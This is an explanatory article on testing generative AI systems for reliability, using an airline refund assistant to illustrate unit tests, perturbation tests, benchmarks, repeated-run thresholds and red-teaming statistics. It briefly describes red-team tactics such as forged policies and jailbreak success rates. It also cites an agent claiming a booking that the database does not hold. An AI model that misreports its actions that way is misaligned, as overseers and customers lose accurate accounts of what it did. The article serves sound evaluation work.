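# Testing generative AI for reliability: unit tests, perturbation tests, benchmarks and model-graded evaluation

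## What does it mean to test a generative AI system for reliability?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, code or other content in response to a request. Many run on a large language model, a neural network that writes text one fragment at a time, and some can also take actions such as searching records, filling in forms and moving money. Testing such a system means giving it inputs under controlled conditions and deciding whether its behavior is acceptable. One property a test can address is reliability, the degree to which a system does its task dependably across repeated runs, ordinary variation in input and minor faults, such as a slow database.

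Suppose an airline runs a chat assistant that handles refund requests. When a customer sends a message, the assistant reads the airline's refund policy, looks up the booking, and then either answers the question or issues a refund. Under the policy, customers who cancel within 24 hours of booking get the full fare back. After that, the holder of a flexible ticket gets the fare minus a $50 fee, and the holder of a basic ticket gets nothing. So a customer who cancels a flexible ticket bought three weeks ago for $320 should receive $270.

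Chatbot mistakes have led to court cases. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case about an airline chatbot that gave inaccurate information on bereavement fares.

### Why generative systems are hard to test

This policy would be easy to test in conventional software. A refund calculator takes a fare, a ticket type and a date, and returns the same number every time for the same inputs. A tester can pick a few cases on either side of the 24-hour limit and compare the results with a list of right answers. Each part of that procedure gets harder when a language model replaces the calculator.

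The output varies between runs. A language model normally picks each fragment of text by a weighted random draw, so the same message about the same booking can produce a $270 refund one time and a refusal the next. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes running each test case several times because a system that passes a task on one run may fail it on another.

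Many different outputs are also acceptable. "You will get $270 back" and "We refund your fare of $320, less the $50 fee" are both right, and a test that looks for one exact sentence would reject the other. People sometimes disagree about what counts as success. In τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight and found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written. Anthropic's engineers thought its solution was better for the customer, but an airline might well consider it a failure.

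Nobody can list every possible input either, so testers always work from a sample. Customers misspell words, switch languages, ask about two bookings in one message or change their minds halfway through, and any of this can happen with any of the airline's bookings.

The underlying model may also change, because an airline typically rents it from a provider that updates or retires it on its own schedule. Pan and colleagues therefore conclude that whenever the model, the prompt, a tool or a policy changes, the system's owner should record the change and retest whatever it affects, because evidence from the old configuration may no longer hold.

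### The oracle problem

Every test needs an oracle, which is whatever decides whether an output is correct. It can be an answer key, a program, a person or another model. Mughal (2026) remarks in *LLM-Based Test Oracles* that a test is only as good as its oracle. With many programs, a tester cannot easily work out the correct output beforehand. Software engineers knew this problem long before language models, and generative AI makes it worse because many different outputs can be acceptable.

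Testing a generative AI system runs into the oracle problem, which, according to *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), arises wherever the only way to check an output is to redo the system's work, by hand or by some expensive act of judgement. The problem is severe for generative systems. *Software Testing of Generative AI Systems* (2023) cites tasks that have no single correct answer or require subjective judgement, and the cost of having people label the very large number of test cases needed.

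This problem affects only part of the refund assistant's answer. A ten-line program can work out from the booking and the policy that the customer should get $270, so the amount has a simple oracle. The explanation has no such oracle, so a person has to read it to check whether the assistant stated the fee correctly, left out something the customer needed to know, or implied that a basic ticket would have been refundable too. That person has to know the policy as well as the assistant should.

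### The model and the application built on it

The refund assistant consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions, the policy text, the booking lookup and the refund tool. Evaluating an agent (a system that acts through tools) means evaluating the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic notes. A model with excellent scores on public tests will still pay out the wrong sums if someone has loaded last year's policy. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, its language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it, though no single part seems to have failed when examined alone.

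The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates output tests, which treat the whole application as a black box, from component tests, which examine its parts. Component tests are useful even when the answers look right, because an application can answer correctly even though its search step fetched irrelevant documents. An owner who sees only the answer has no warning that the search step may cause a failure later.

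An application also has effects outside the chat window. Anthropic's engineers distinguish the record of a conversation from the state the agent leaves behind. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. To find out whether the customer got $270, a tester of the refund assistant should check the payment record before the chat.

### What red-teaming shows

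Red-teaming is a deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a system misbehave. A red team working on the refund assistant might paste a forged policy into the chat, pose as an airline manager, or argue for thirty messages until the assistant refunds a basic ticket. IMDA also counts harmless probing with unclear prompts as red-teaming, but the adversarial search sets it apart from other tests. Red teams often test the whole application. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team describes its work as imitating real attacks on end-to-end systems, which safety benchmarks for models leave out.

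A single successful attack proves that a failure exists. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this use of red-teaming an "existence proof". If the forged policy gets the assistant to issue one refund, the owner knows that the trick can work and has an example to test a fix against. But the proof holds only if the oracle is right to count the response as a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues read 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large study of jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model past its safety rules). One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and a model that answers it has arguably done nothing wrong.

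A red-team attack doesn't measure how often a system fails for ordinary users, because red-teamers pick inputs they hope will fail and can keep trying. If a prompt works one time in a hundred and an attacker sends it 392 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise, in which one jailbreak method scored 89% with 392 responses per prompt to choose from, while its rival scored 31% with one response. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent the 160 prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat without a jailbreak, fifty times each and with the randomness turned up. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as a success. The earlier study had reported 88% for the best of its 17 jailbreak methods, though with a different grader.

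Even the wording of the red team's instructions affects the result. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions that named different harms more or less precisely. They gave every version to the same attacking model, which made 22,500 attacks on five target models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples of harm, and less often when they defined the harm. They also succeeded more often with short or long instructions than with medium-length ones. The target models were the same throughout, so an attack success rate reflects how the red team searched for failures at least as much as it reflects the system being tested.

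A red team can easily find no failures in a system that does sometimes fail. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how likely this is. If a system fails on a share *p* of test prompts, and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a failure rate of one in a thousand and 520 prompts, that chance is 59%. If all 520 prompts pass, the highest failure rate compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is 0.57%. At that rate, an airline with 10,000 refund chats a day would have about 57 failures daily.

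That calculation also assumes that customers write messages like the testers' prompts. Suppose the assistant resists every forged policy but miscalculates whenever a customer has already flown one leg of a return trip. A test made up of forged policies would miss this fault, but customers would run into it every day. Kaur argues more generally that finding no failures on one set of prompts puts no upper limit on failures in real use, unless the tester has reason to think that real inputs resemble those prompts.

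A red-team session often doesn't support even the 0.57% limit, because a skilled attacker builds each attempt on the previous one, so the attempts are far from independent. Kaur counts the whole session as one trial, however many prompts it contains.

Kaur thinks clean results have some value, and the same arithmetic supports this. A system that failed on 1% of prompts would pass all 520 only about once in 200 tries, so a clean result is strong evidence against a fault that common. A single clean session can also be useful evidence if the testers know how often their method detects a flawed system and how often it wrongly flags a sound one. If those rates were 90% and 10%, for example, one clean session would multiply the odds that the system is sound by nine. To learn the first rate, testers would have to try the method on a system with a known flaw, and almost no laboratory reports having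 measured it. A clean result therefore proves little about rare failures, and even less about inputs that nobody tried.

### Reliability, capability and resistance to attack

A system's reliability is how dependably it does what it is capable of doing. The usual measure, the average share of tasks completed, doesn't separate reliability from capability. Suppose two airline refund assistants each get 80% of cases right. One fails on every part-used ticket and on nothing else, so the airline can send those customers to a human agent. The other fails on one customer in five at random, so the airline can't tell in advance which customers to send. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this argument against relying on accuracy alone in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, and point out that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its limits. They tested 15 models on two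 benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

They divide reliability into four dimensions, which they take from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures cost lives:

- **Consistency:** the system behaves the same way when someone runs it repeatedly under identical conditions.
- **Robustness:** the system keeps working, or gets worse only gradually, when wording, data formats or tools depart from the ideal.
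- **Predictability:** the system's stated confidence gives fair warning of when it is likely to fail.
- **Bounded severity:** when the system does fail, the damage stays within acceptable limits.

Rabanser and colleagues call the last of these "safety", in a deliberately narrow sense, and each dimension has its own metrics.

Rabanser and colleagues confine reliability to natural variation and incidental faults, leaving out adversarial attacks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), however, calls a system robust only if it also withstands inputs designed to make it fail. For the airline, it is more useful to keep reliability separate from resistance to attack. An assistant that refused every refund would be very hard to defraud but useless, and one that served honest customers perfectly might still accept a forged policy.

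A claim of reliability also needs a stated scope. Pan and colleagues require a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence. For the refund assistant, the definition of failure should cover more than wrong amounts. Showing one customer another's booking is a failure even if the refund is correct. But an assistant that cannot find the relevant rule and passes the case to a person has done its job, and Pan and colleagues would count that as reliable behaviour.

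### Four questions for the assistant's owner

The airline would use red-teaming to look for ways to defraud the assistant. The assistant's owner has other questions about everyday service, and a different family of tests addresses each one.

| The owner's question | Tests that address it |
|---|---|
| Does the assistant still do what it must after a change? | Unit tests: small fixed checks of one required behaviour, such as the $270 refund on the $320 flexible ticket |
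| Does its answer stay the same when only the wording changes, and change when the facts do? | Perturbation tests: controlled changes to an input, such as a rephrased request or a different booking date |
| If it handles a case correctly once, will it do so again? | Repeated runs of the same case under the same conditions |
| How often is it right across many kinds of request, and would another model do better? | Benchmarks: fixed collections of test cases with a scoring rule |

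All of these tests need an oracle, which is a way to decide whether an output is correct. Payment records can verify the amounts, but someone has to read the explanations, and few airlines could pay people to read thousands of chats before every update. A common substitute is a second language model, known as a judge, which grades the assistant's messages against written criteria but also makes mistakes.

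## How can a unit test check output that has many right answers?

In conventional software, a unit test runs one small piece of a program on a chosen input and checks the result against a rule called an assertion. For a refund calculator, the assertion might be that the refund for the $320 flexible ticket equals 270.

Because a chat assistant's correct messages vary in wording, testers assert a property that all acceptable outputs share, such as "the message states the right amount" or "the customer's card received $270", instead of asserting equality with one expected output. Each property covers only part of a good answer, so a test usually combines several assertions and passes only if they all hold.

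### What an assertion can check

The simplest assertions check format. If another program has to read the assistant's output, a test can check that the output is valid JSON (a standard text format for structured data), has every required field, and holds only permitted values in those fields. Content checks look for words that must or must not appear. They often use a pattern that matches several ways of writing the same thing, such as "$270", "$270.00" and "270 dollars".

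A unit test for a numeric answer should allow a tolerance. Anthropic describes a grader for CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results, that rejected "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…". After engineers fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%. But too wide a tolerance accepts wrong answers. For the $270 refund, a tolerance of one cent absorbs rounding in a currency conversion, but a tolerance of 20% would accept $320, the full fare without the fee deducted.

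When a system uses tools, a test can inspect its tool calls. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, issue a refund of no more than $100 and send a confirmation. Anthropic's engineers advise against requiring an exact sequence of calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the tester did not foresee.

A test can also check the database after the conversation instead of the steps the agent took. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of τ²-bench, does this for simulated shop and airline conversations in which a language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and to know how much money she could save. The agent passes if that return is the only change to the database and the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". The rest of the conversation can vary.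 This method works only if each request has a single correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran trial conversations and reworded the customers' instructions until they found no ambiguity.

### Five assertions for the refund assistant

Suppose the test case is again the $320 flexible ticket, cancelled three weeks after booking. The airline's tester might write these assertions:

| Assertion | What it would miss |
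|---|---|
| The refund request is valid JSON with a booking number, an amount and a currency | A well-formed request for $320 |
| The final message contains "$270" | "You would have received $270, but your ticket does not qualify" |
| The final message does not contain "full refund" | "We will return everything you paid" |
| The assistant looked up the booking before it called the refund tool | An assistant that looked up the booking and ignored the ticket type |
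| The payment database shows one new refund, of $270 to within a cent, on the customer's original card, and no other change | A correct payment with a false explanation |

The third assertion would also reject a good answer: "You can't get a full refund because you booked more than 24 hours ago."

Together the five are much stronger than any one of them, but an assistant could satisfy them all and still tell the customer that the missing $50 was an airport tax, or pay before the customer had agreed to cancel. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in τ-bench, where an agent can pass after processing a return that the customer never confirmed. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) partly addresses this by separately auditing what τ-bench agents did and what they told customers about the policy.

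### Running generated code against tests

If the output is a program, the tester can run it. Suppose the airline asks a language model to write the refund calculator. Two correct programs may share almost no code, but both must return 270 for the $320 ticket, so the tester can check either one with ordinary unit tests.

The grade then depends on the choice of test inputs. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, examined AtCoder, a programming contest site that uses hidden tests to judge submitted programs. They gave AI coding agents each problem statement and one correct solution, and had them write inputs likely to expose mistakes. They then ran these inputs on 20,375 human-written programs that AtCoder had accepted. They counted a program as buggy only if it disagreed with the consensus of other accepted solutions on an input that the problem allowed.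 One agent's tests exposed 589 buggy programs, or 2.9%, and five agents' tests together exposed 906. But AtCoder's own tests did slightly better than any agent's at catching programs already known to be wrong.

Tests written by models can also be too strict. The usual check is that they fail on the faulty program and pass on one known repair. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also requires them to accept other correct repairs and reject incorrect ones. The best system's tests passed the usual check on 59% of 619 tasks but met all the requirements on only 9%.

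Code that rightly passes its tests may still be unfit for use. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), agents from early 2025 attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. They often wrote working code that the projects could not use as it stood. Its faults included poor formatting, missing tests and low general quality.

### CheckList

Researchers were applying unit tests to language software before chat assistants became common. Many systems then were classifiers, such as sentiment classifiers, which label a text positive, negative or neutral. Developers usually judged a classifier by its accuracy on examples kept back from training. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) argued in *Beyond Accuracy* that this figure often overstates performance and hides where a model fails. They proposed an alternative called CheckList, a testing method with accompanying software.

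CheckList arranges tests in a grid. The rows are capabilities that most language tasks need, such as handling negation, names, typing errors, synonyms, pronouns and the order of events. The columns are three types of test:

- **Minimum functionality test:** a set of simple examples with known answers, all aimed at one behaviour. A sentiment classifier should label "I didn't love the food" negative.
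- **Invariance test:** a change to the input that should leave the answer alone, such as replacing one place name with another.
- **Directional expectation test:** a change that should move the answer in a known direction, if at all. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make its sentiment more positive.

Only the first type needs known answers. The other two rely on metamorphic relations, which are rules for how the outputs should relate to each other when the input changes in a given way.

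A tester can produce many examples quickly by writing a template, such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", and a list of words for each slot. Two negations, two verbs and three things give 12 sentences, and longer lists give hundreds. The software can also use a language model to suggest words, and the tester picks the suitable ones.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList on commercial sentiment classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Google's classifier failed on 76.4% of the sentences from the negation template above. All three failed on at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Few customers write like the templates, so these percentages are not error rates on real reviews, but they do show a weakness that an average can hide. BERT, a research model, was 91.5% accurate on the sentences with negation in a standard test set, yet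 it failed on 84.8% of the template sentences with the negation at the end.

Two user studies tested whether CheckList helps people find faults. In the first, the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment classifier spent about five hours with the method. The team already tested its product on public and in-house benchmarks, but it thought of about 30 new tests, implemented about 20 and found many unknown bugs. The second study gave 18 practitioners two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions:

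| Help given | Tests written, on average | Examples per test | Bugs worth fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| List of capabilities | 10.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| List of capabilities and templates | 13.5 | 198.0 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came with the list of capabilities. Templates increased the number of examples about fortyfold but added less than one bug found per person. With six people in each group, that smaller increase may be due to chance.

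Other researchers have since adapted CheckList to hate-speech detection, machine translation, clinical text and 12 types of language, according to *AutoTestForge* (2025). It also notes that templates are complicated to design and rarely capture how capabilities interact, and that newer tools such as TestAug use language models to ease these problems. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to general-purpose models and found failures in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

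### Tests generated from a prompt

An application's prompt already states much of what its output should look like. PromptPex, a tool that Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues (2025), in *PromptPex*, describe, uses language models to turn those statements into tests:

1. It extracts an input specification, which describes what counts as a valid input.
2. It extracts output rules, each of which someone could check without seeing the input.
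3. It writes the inverse of each rule, a statement that contradicts it.
4. It writes valid inputs aimed at each rule and each inverse.
5. It runs the prompt on those inputs, and a judge decides whether each output complies with the prompt.

Inverse rules help find inputs that could make a model break the original rule. One prompt requires the model to return only a word's part-of-speech tag. PromptPex used an inverse rule to choose the word "play", which can be a noun or a verb, so the model might return two tags. For the refund assistant, a rule might be "always state the fee", and its inverse "leave out the fee". A matching test input would be the customer message "Yes or no only, do I get money back?"

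Sharma and colleagues tried PromptPex on 22 prompts and four models. Every model broke rules more often on PromptPex's tests than on tests that GPT-5 wrote from detailed instructions but without extracted rules. Tests based on inverse rules led to more rule-breaking than tests based on the rules themselves. On average, 89% of the extracted rules had a basis in the prompt. Some of the others revealed gaps in the prompts. For example, a prompt for sorting news articles had no instruction for an article that fits two categories.

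PromptPex checks whether a reply follows the prompt's rules, which is a weaker test than whether the reply is correct. Its judge model is given neither the input nor an answer key, so "Your refund is $320 and the fee is $0" would satisfy a rule requiring the assistant to state the amount and the fee. To catch the error, a person has to add the right answer, $270. The tool also doesn't handle multi-turn conversations, so it could test only single replies.

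Failures reported by automatic graders need checking too. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) derived tests from the safety claims that developers publish about their models. They looked for requests that a model refused at first but answered when reworded. Automatic classifiers flagged 312 such cases, but human reviewers confirmed only 19. In the rest, the rewording had changed the request's intent or the model had not really complied.

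### Regression testing

A regression is a fault in something that used to work. To catch regressions, a team reruns a fixed set of test cases after every change to the system.

A sensible-looking prompt edit can improve results on one task and worsen them on another, so testing only the first task would miss the regression. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) compared five versions of a prompt on three kinds of task, with 30 cases of each, using two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. When Commey added generic rules to the user's prompt, the number of cases Qwen passed rose from 4 to 22 for extracting data as JSON, but fell from 26 to 9 for answering questions from supplied documents with citations.

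The drop from 26 to 9 is too large for the choice of cases to explain, but Llama 3's rise from 19 to 22 on the same questions could easily be chance. The checks covered only citation marks and expected terms, so an answer could fail without being false. Both models are far weaker than current leading ones, which may react differently to the same rules. The experiment is still a good reason to rerun every group of tests after a prompt edit, including those that seem unrelated to it.

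Google's *Run evaluations*, a guide for web developers, recommends 10 to 30 handwritten inputs for rule-based tests on every code change, and about 1,000 inputs before a major release. Anthropic's engineers suggest starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. Tasks the agent has learned to do well can move into the regression set, where the pass rate should stay near 100%. In Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI*, the team responsible for each failure in live use writes a permanent test for it and adds it to the set.

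A fixed set of test cases makes results comparable, but a team that keeps editing its prompt until those cases pass may end up with a prompt that works only on them. Google therefore recommends a final test on 1,000 inputs freshly drawn from a large unseen pool.

### Setting a threshold over several runs

The assistant's output varies, so a test of it can pass once and fail the next time with no change to the system. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) likens this to a "flaky" test in conventional software. If the refund assistant handles each of 30 cases correctly 99% of the time, the chance that at least one fails in a single pass is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%, so a rule that any failure blocks a release would often block a sound version. Single runs also often miss real declines. If an update cuts the success rate on the $320 ticket from 90% to 70%, a single run will still pass 70%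 of the time.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends running each case 10 to 50 times and requiring a minimum share of successes. For a task that should succeed 90% of the time, it suggests a threshold of 80%, to allow for chance. The number of runs matters a great deal:

| Rule | Chance of passing at a true success rate of 90% | Chance of passing at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| At least 8 successes in 10 runs | 93% | 38% |
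| At least 40 successes in 50 runs | 99% | 8% |

For safety-critical tasks, the guide requires every run to succeed. Even if all 50 of 50 runs succeed, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6%. The same calculation applies to a red-team test that finds no failures.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail. The tester calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range of true success rates compatible with the results. The system passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, and fails if the whole interval is below it. With a threshold of 85%, 45 successes in 50 runs are inconclusive because the interval extends down to 79%. The result is still inconclusive at 90 successes in 100 runs, but the system passes at 180 in 200, where the lower end of the interval is just above 85%.

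Comparing two versions takes more runs. If the old success rate is *p* and the new one is *q*, Bhardwaj's formula for the number of runs of each version is

*n* = (*a* + *b*)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

Here *a* is 1.645 for a 5% risk of a false alarm, and *b* is 1.282 for a 10% risk of missing a real drop. To detect a fall from 90% to 80%, each version needs 215 runs per case. A set of 50 cases therefore needs 10,750 runs of the new version alone. At the $5 to $15 per run that Bhardwaj gives for complex agents, the check would cost more than $50,000. Simple agents are far cheaper. Bhardwaj's own experiments cost $227 for 7,605 runs, and at that rate the same check would cost a little over $300. A tester can also stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough either way, which cut the number of runs by 78% in those experiments.

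### Faulty assertions and untested behaviour

Running a test more times doesn't help if its assertion is wrong. In many of τ-bench's airline tasks, the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, including a request for a cancellation and refund. The refund assistant's tests would have the same weakness if the test for a basic ticket checked only that no money moved. The tester should also require a reply that explains the refusal, and should include flexible tickets so that an assistant that never gives refunds would fail.

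Other assertions reject good output. Some tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, have done this. Under one of Racharak and colleagues' rules, a model's answer should reverse when the tester adds a negation. Their example changes "Would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" to "Would it be not uncommon…?" The right answer to both questions is no, so a model that answered both correctly would break the rule.

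A tester can look for such faults by testing the tests. Anthropic's engineers recommend writing a reference solution for each task, a known good output that must pass. Software engineers also use mutation testing, in which they plant a fault and see whether any test fails. Bhardwaj extends it to an agent's prompts, tools and models. The airline could delete the $50 fee from the assistant's copy of the policy and rerun the tests. If every test still passed, none would be checking the fee.

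Neither method finds errors in cases that nobody thought to test, such as refunds for partly used return tickets. The airline can add a test for that case after the first complaint, but by then a customer has received the wrong refund.

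## How does perturbation testing find errors without an answer key?

Suppose a customer has flown one leg of a return trip and asks the airline's AI assistant to refund the other. The tester may not know the right amount, which depends on how the airline splits the fare between the legs. But the amount should not depend on how the customer words the request. If the assistant offers $140 for one wording and $95 for another, at least one amount is wrong.

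Perturbation tests rely on comparisons like this one, a method software engineers call metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) traces it to a 1998 report by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu. CheckList's invariance and directional expectation tests use the same method.

### Metamorphic relations

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation, the rule behind each such test, as an implication. If f(x) is the system's output for input x, then for two inputs:

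If R_in(x₁, x₂) holds, then R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂)) must hold.

For a program that squares numbers, R_in could be "x₂ is the negative of x₁", and R_out could be "the two outputs are equal". If the program returns 151,321 for 389 and 151,231 for −389, we know it has made a mistake without working out the square of 389.

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), stresses that this works only if the relation is a necessary condition of correctness. Any system that answers both inputs correctly must satisfy the relation. If the outputs break it, the system got at least one of them wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

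Outputs that satisfy the relation can still be wrong. Suppose the right refund is $270 and the assistant offers $320 in reply to both wordings. The test passes because the amounts agree. This happens whenever a fault affects both answers in the same way, for example if someone has deleted the $50 fee from the assistant's copy of the policy. Zheng and colleagues describe the same weakness in tests for invented facts, where a model that repeats a false claim under every wording will pass. A unit test that expects $270 would catch the missing fee, so perturbation tests cannot replace unit tests where the answer is known.

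### Three relations for the refund assistant

Suppose the airline also pays compensation for delayed flights, and longer delays earn more. The tester could write these relations:

| Change to the input | Expected relation between the outputs | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the request and keep every fact | The refund is the same | $270 for one wording, $320 for the other |
| Change the customer's name, in both the message and the booking | The refund is the same | A refund for one name, a refusal for the other |
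| Lengthen the delay from four hours to seven and change nothing else | The compensation is the same or higher | $200 for four hours, $100 for seven |

A test of the first relation has five steps:

1. **Source input:** the tester takes a message, perhaps from an old chat, with a matching test booking. Nobody has to work out the right refund.
2. **Transformation:** a program or a language model makes the change. A short program can swap a name, but paraphrasing usually takes a language model.
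3. **Follow-up input:** the changed message becomes the second input. Someone should check, at least on a sample, that it still states the same facts.
4. **Comparison:** the assistant handles both messages, each with a fresh copy of the booking database. Otherwise it might rightly refuse the second request because it had already refunded the ticket.
5. **Verdict:** if the two refunds differ, the test reports a violation.

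A perturbation test can compare the results of the assistant's actions instead of its wording. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) pairs task descriptions that should leave the system in the same final state, such as a booked meeting, and ignores differences in the steps and the reply. For the airline, the test would compare payment records.

The delay relation is weak, because an assistant that pays $150 for every delay would pass. The tester could instead require the payment to rise by exactly $100 between a four-hour delay and a seven-hour one, but would then have to look up the compensation rules and might as well write an answer key. Zheng and colleagues describe the general difficulty that overly weak relations miss failures and overly strong ones raise false alarms.

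The method is attractive because it can produce many tests without any labelling. A tester with three relations and 2,000 old messages about delayed flights can generate 6,000 pairs. Terragni suggests that teams start with five to ten relations specific to their own system.

### What half a million tests found

Cho and colleagues ran the largest test of the method on language models. They searched 1,024 papers, collected 191 relations for language tasks, and implemented 36 of them in a tool called LLMorph.

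*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) describes a fault the tool found in GPT-4o. The model received a sentence stating that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque. Using only that sentence, it had to say which geological features glaciers form, or answer "unknown". It correctly answered "unknown", but when the tool added random spaces to the text, it answered "cirque".

For the main study, Cho and colleagues ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The models answered questions about a passage, decided whether one sentence followed from another, scored sentiment, and named the relationship between two people or things. On average, 18% of tests ended in a violation, from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2. Rates for individual test relations ranged from 0% to 80%. The highest rate came from swapping the two names in a one-way relationship, such as parent and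 child, which should have reversed the model's answer.

The researchers then checked a sample of violations by hand and found that 62% were real faults. The paper gives the sample size as 937 in the introduction but 967 in the detailed results. The introduction also reports a "true positive (FP) rate" of around 60%, which could mean either real faults or false alarms, but the detailed results show that it means real faults. Terragni, one of the paper's authors, later gave the figures as 937 violations and about 62% real.

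So 1,000 test pairs would produce about 180 violations, about 112 of them real faults and 68 false alarms. This is a rough estimate, because the researchers sampled violations equally from every combination of model, task and relation, regardless of how many each had produced. The share of false alarms also varied from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

The study's test data came with answer keys, which the relations did not use. Cho and colleagues could therefore compare the method with ordinary labelled testing of the original inputs:

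| | Original answer matches the key | Original answer does not match the key |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs satisfy the relation | 53% | 27% |
| Outputs break the relation | 11% | 10% |

(The shares are rounded averages over several groupings of the results, so they don't add up exactly to 100% or match the 18% failure rate.)

In 11% of pairs, the outputs violated the relation even though the model had answered the original input correctly, so the labelled test missed any fault in its answer to the changed version. Some of these cases must be false alarms, so the real gain is smaller than 11%. The 27% is a bigger problem for the method, because when the original answer was wrong, the outputs still satisfied the relation almost three times in four. An airline with reliable answers for some of its cases should use them, and keep metamorphic tests for the many inputs that have none.

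The three models are old, and current ones probably break fewer relations, but that would not make the violations easier to interpret. If a newer model made a fifth as many real errors, while flawed edits and comparisons still caused 68 false alarms per 1,000 pairs, only about 22 of 90 violations would be real.

### Where false alarms come from

The most common cause in Cho and colleagues' sample was a transformation that changed the input too much or too little. One edit meant to add a harmless misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. Whether an edit is safe also depends on the task. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review leaves the review positive, but a system that scores sentiment on a scale may be right to raise the score.

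The refund assistant's tests could go wrong in the same way. A paraphrase that turns "I booked yesterday morning" into "I booked recently" removes the detail needed to tell whether the 24-hour rule applies. If the tester changes the customer's name in the message but not in the booking, the assistant should refuse the refund, because the names no longer match.

Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, tried to filter out such edits automatically. In one experiment, they deleted the word that most influenced a small sentiment classifier, and 17.57% of the edits changed its answer. The figure fell to 1.71% when they counted only edits that passed two checks. One check used a model to estimate whether the original and edited sentences implied each other, and the other measured whether the edit had made the sentence less natural.

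Most of the apparent failures therefore came from edits the filter rejected, but the filter is sometimes wrong. When people reviewed a sample from all the experiments, they agreed that the right answer was unchanged in 179 of the 189 edits the meaning check had accepted, but also in 66 of the 108 it had rejected. The fall to 1.71% therefore probably overstates how many failures came from invalid edits. Some bad edits also get through. One of Chen and Besenk's examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", and its scores are good enough to pass both checks.

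The other main cause of false alarms is faulty comparison of free text. Cho and colleagues used a small model to score how similar two answers were in meaning, and treated scores above 0.8 as equivalent. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms occurred because two ways of saying that the answer was unknown scored too low to count as equivalent. Two different answers can also both be right. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I. Comparing refund amounts rather than the assistant's explanations avoids these problems.

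Random variation also makes violations harder to interpret. The assistant may give two different answers to the same message, so a violation doesn't prove that the rewording caused the difference. If only one refund can be right, the violation still reveals an error, but the tester may look for its cause in the wrong place. When Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 failed tests nine more times each, 62% failed in more than half of the ten runs, and 28% failed in all ten.

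Someone has to read the edited inputs to find bad edits, because rerunning a test uses the same edit each time and so doesn't expose them. Among false alarms caused by the edits, 46% recurred in all ten runs.

False alarms matter less when the tester only wants to know whether an update has made the assistant worse, a use Terragni recommends. If the old and new versions both run on the same pairs, a bad edit will often cause a violation in both. A clear rise in the failure rate then suggests that the update made the assistant worse.

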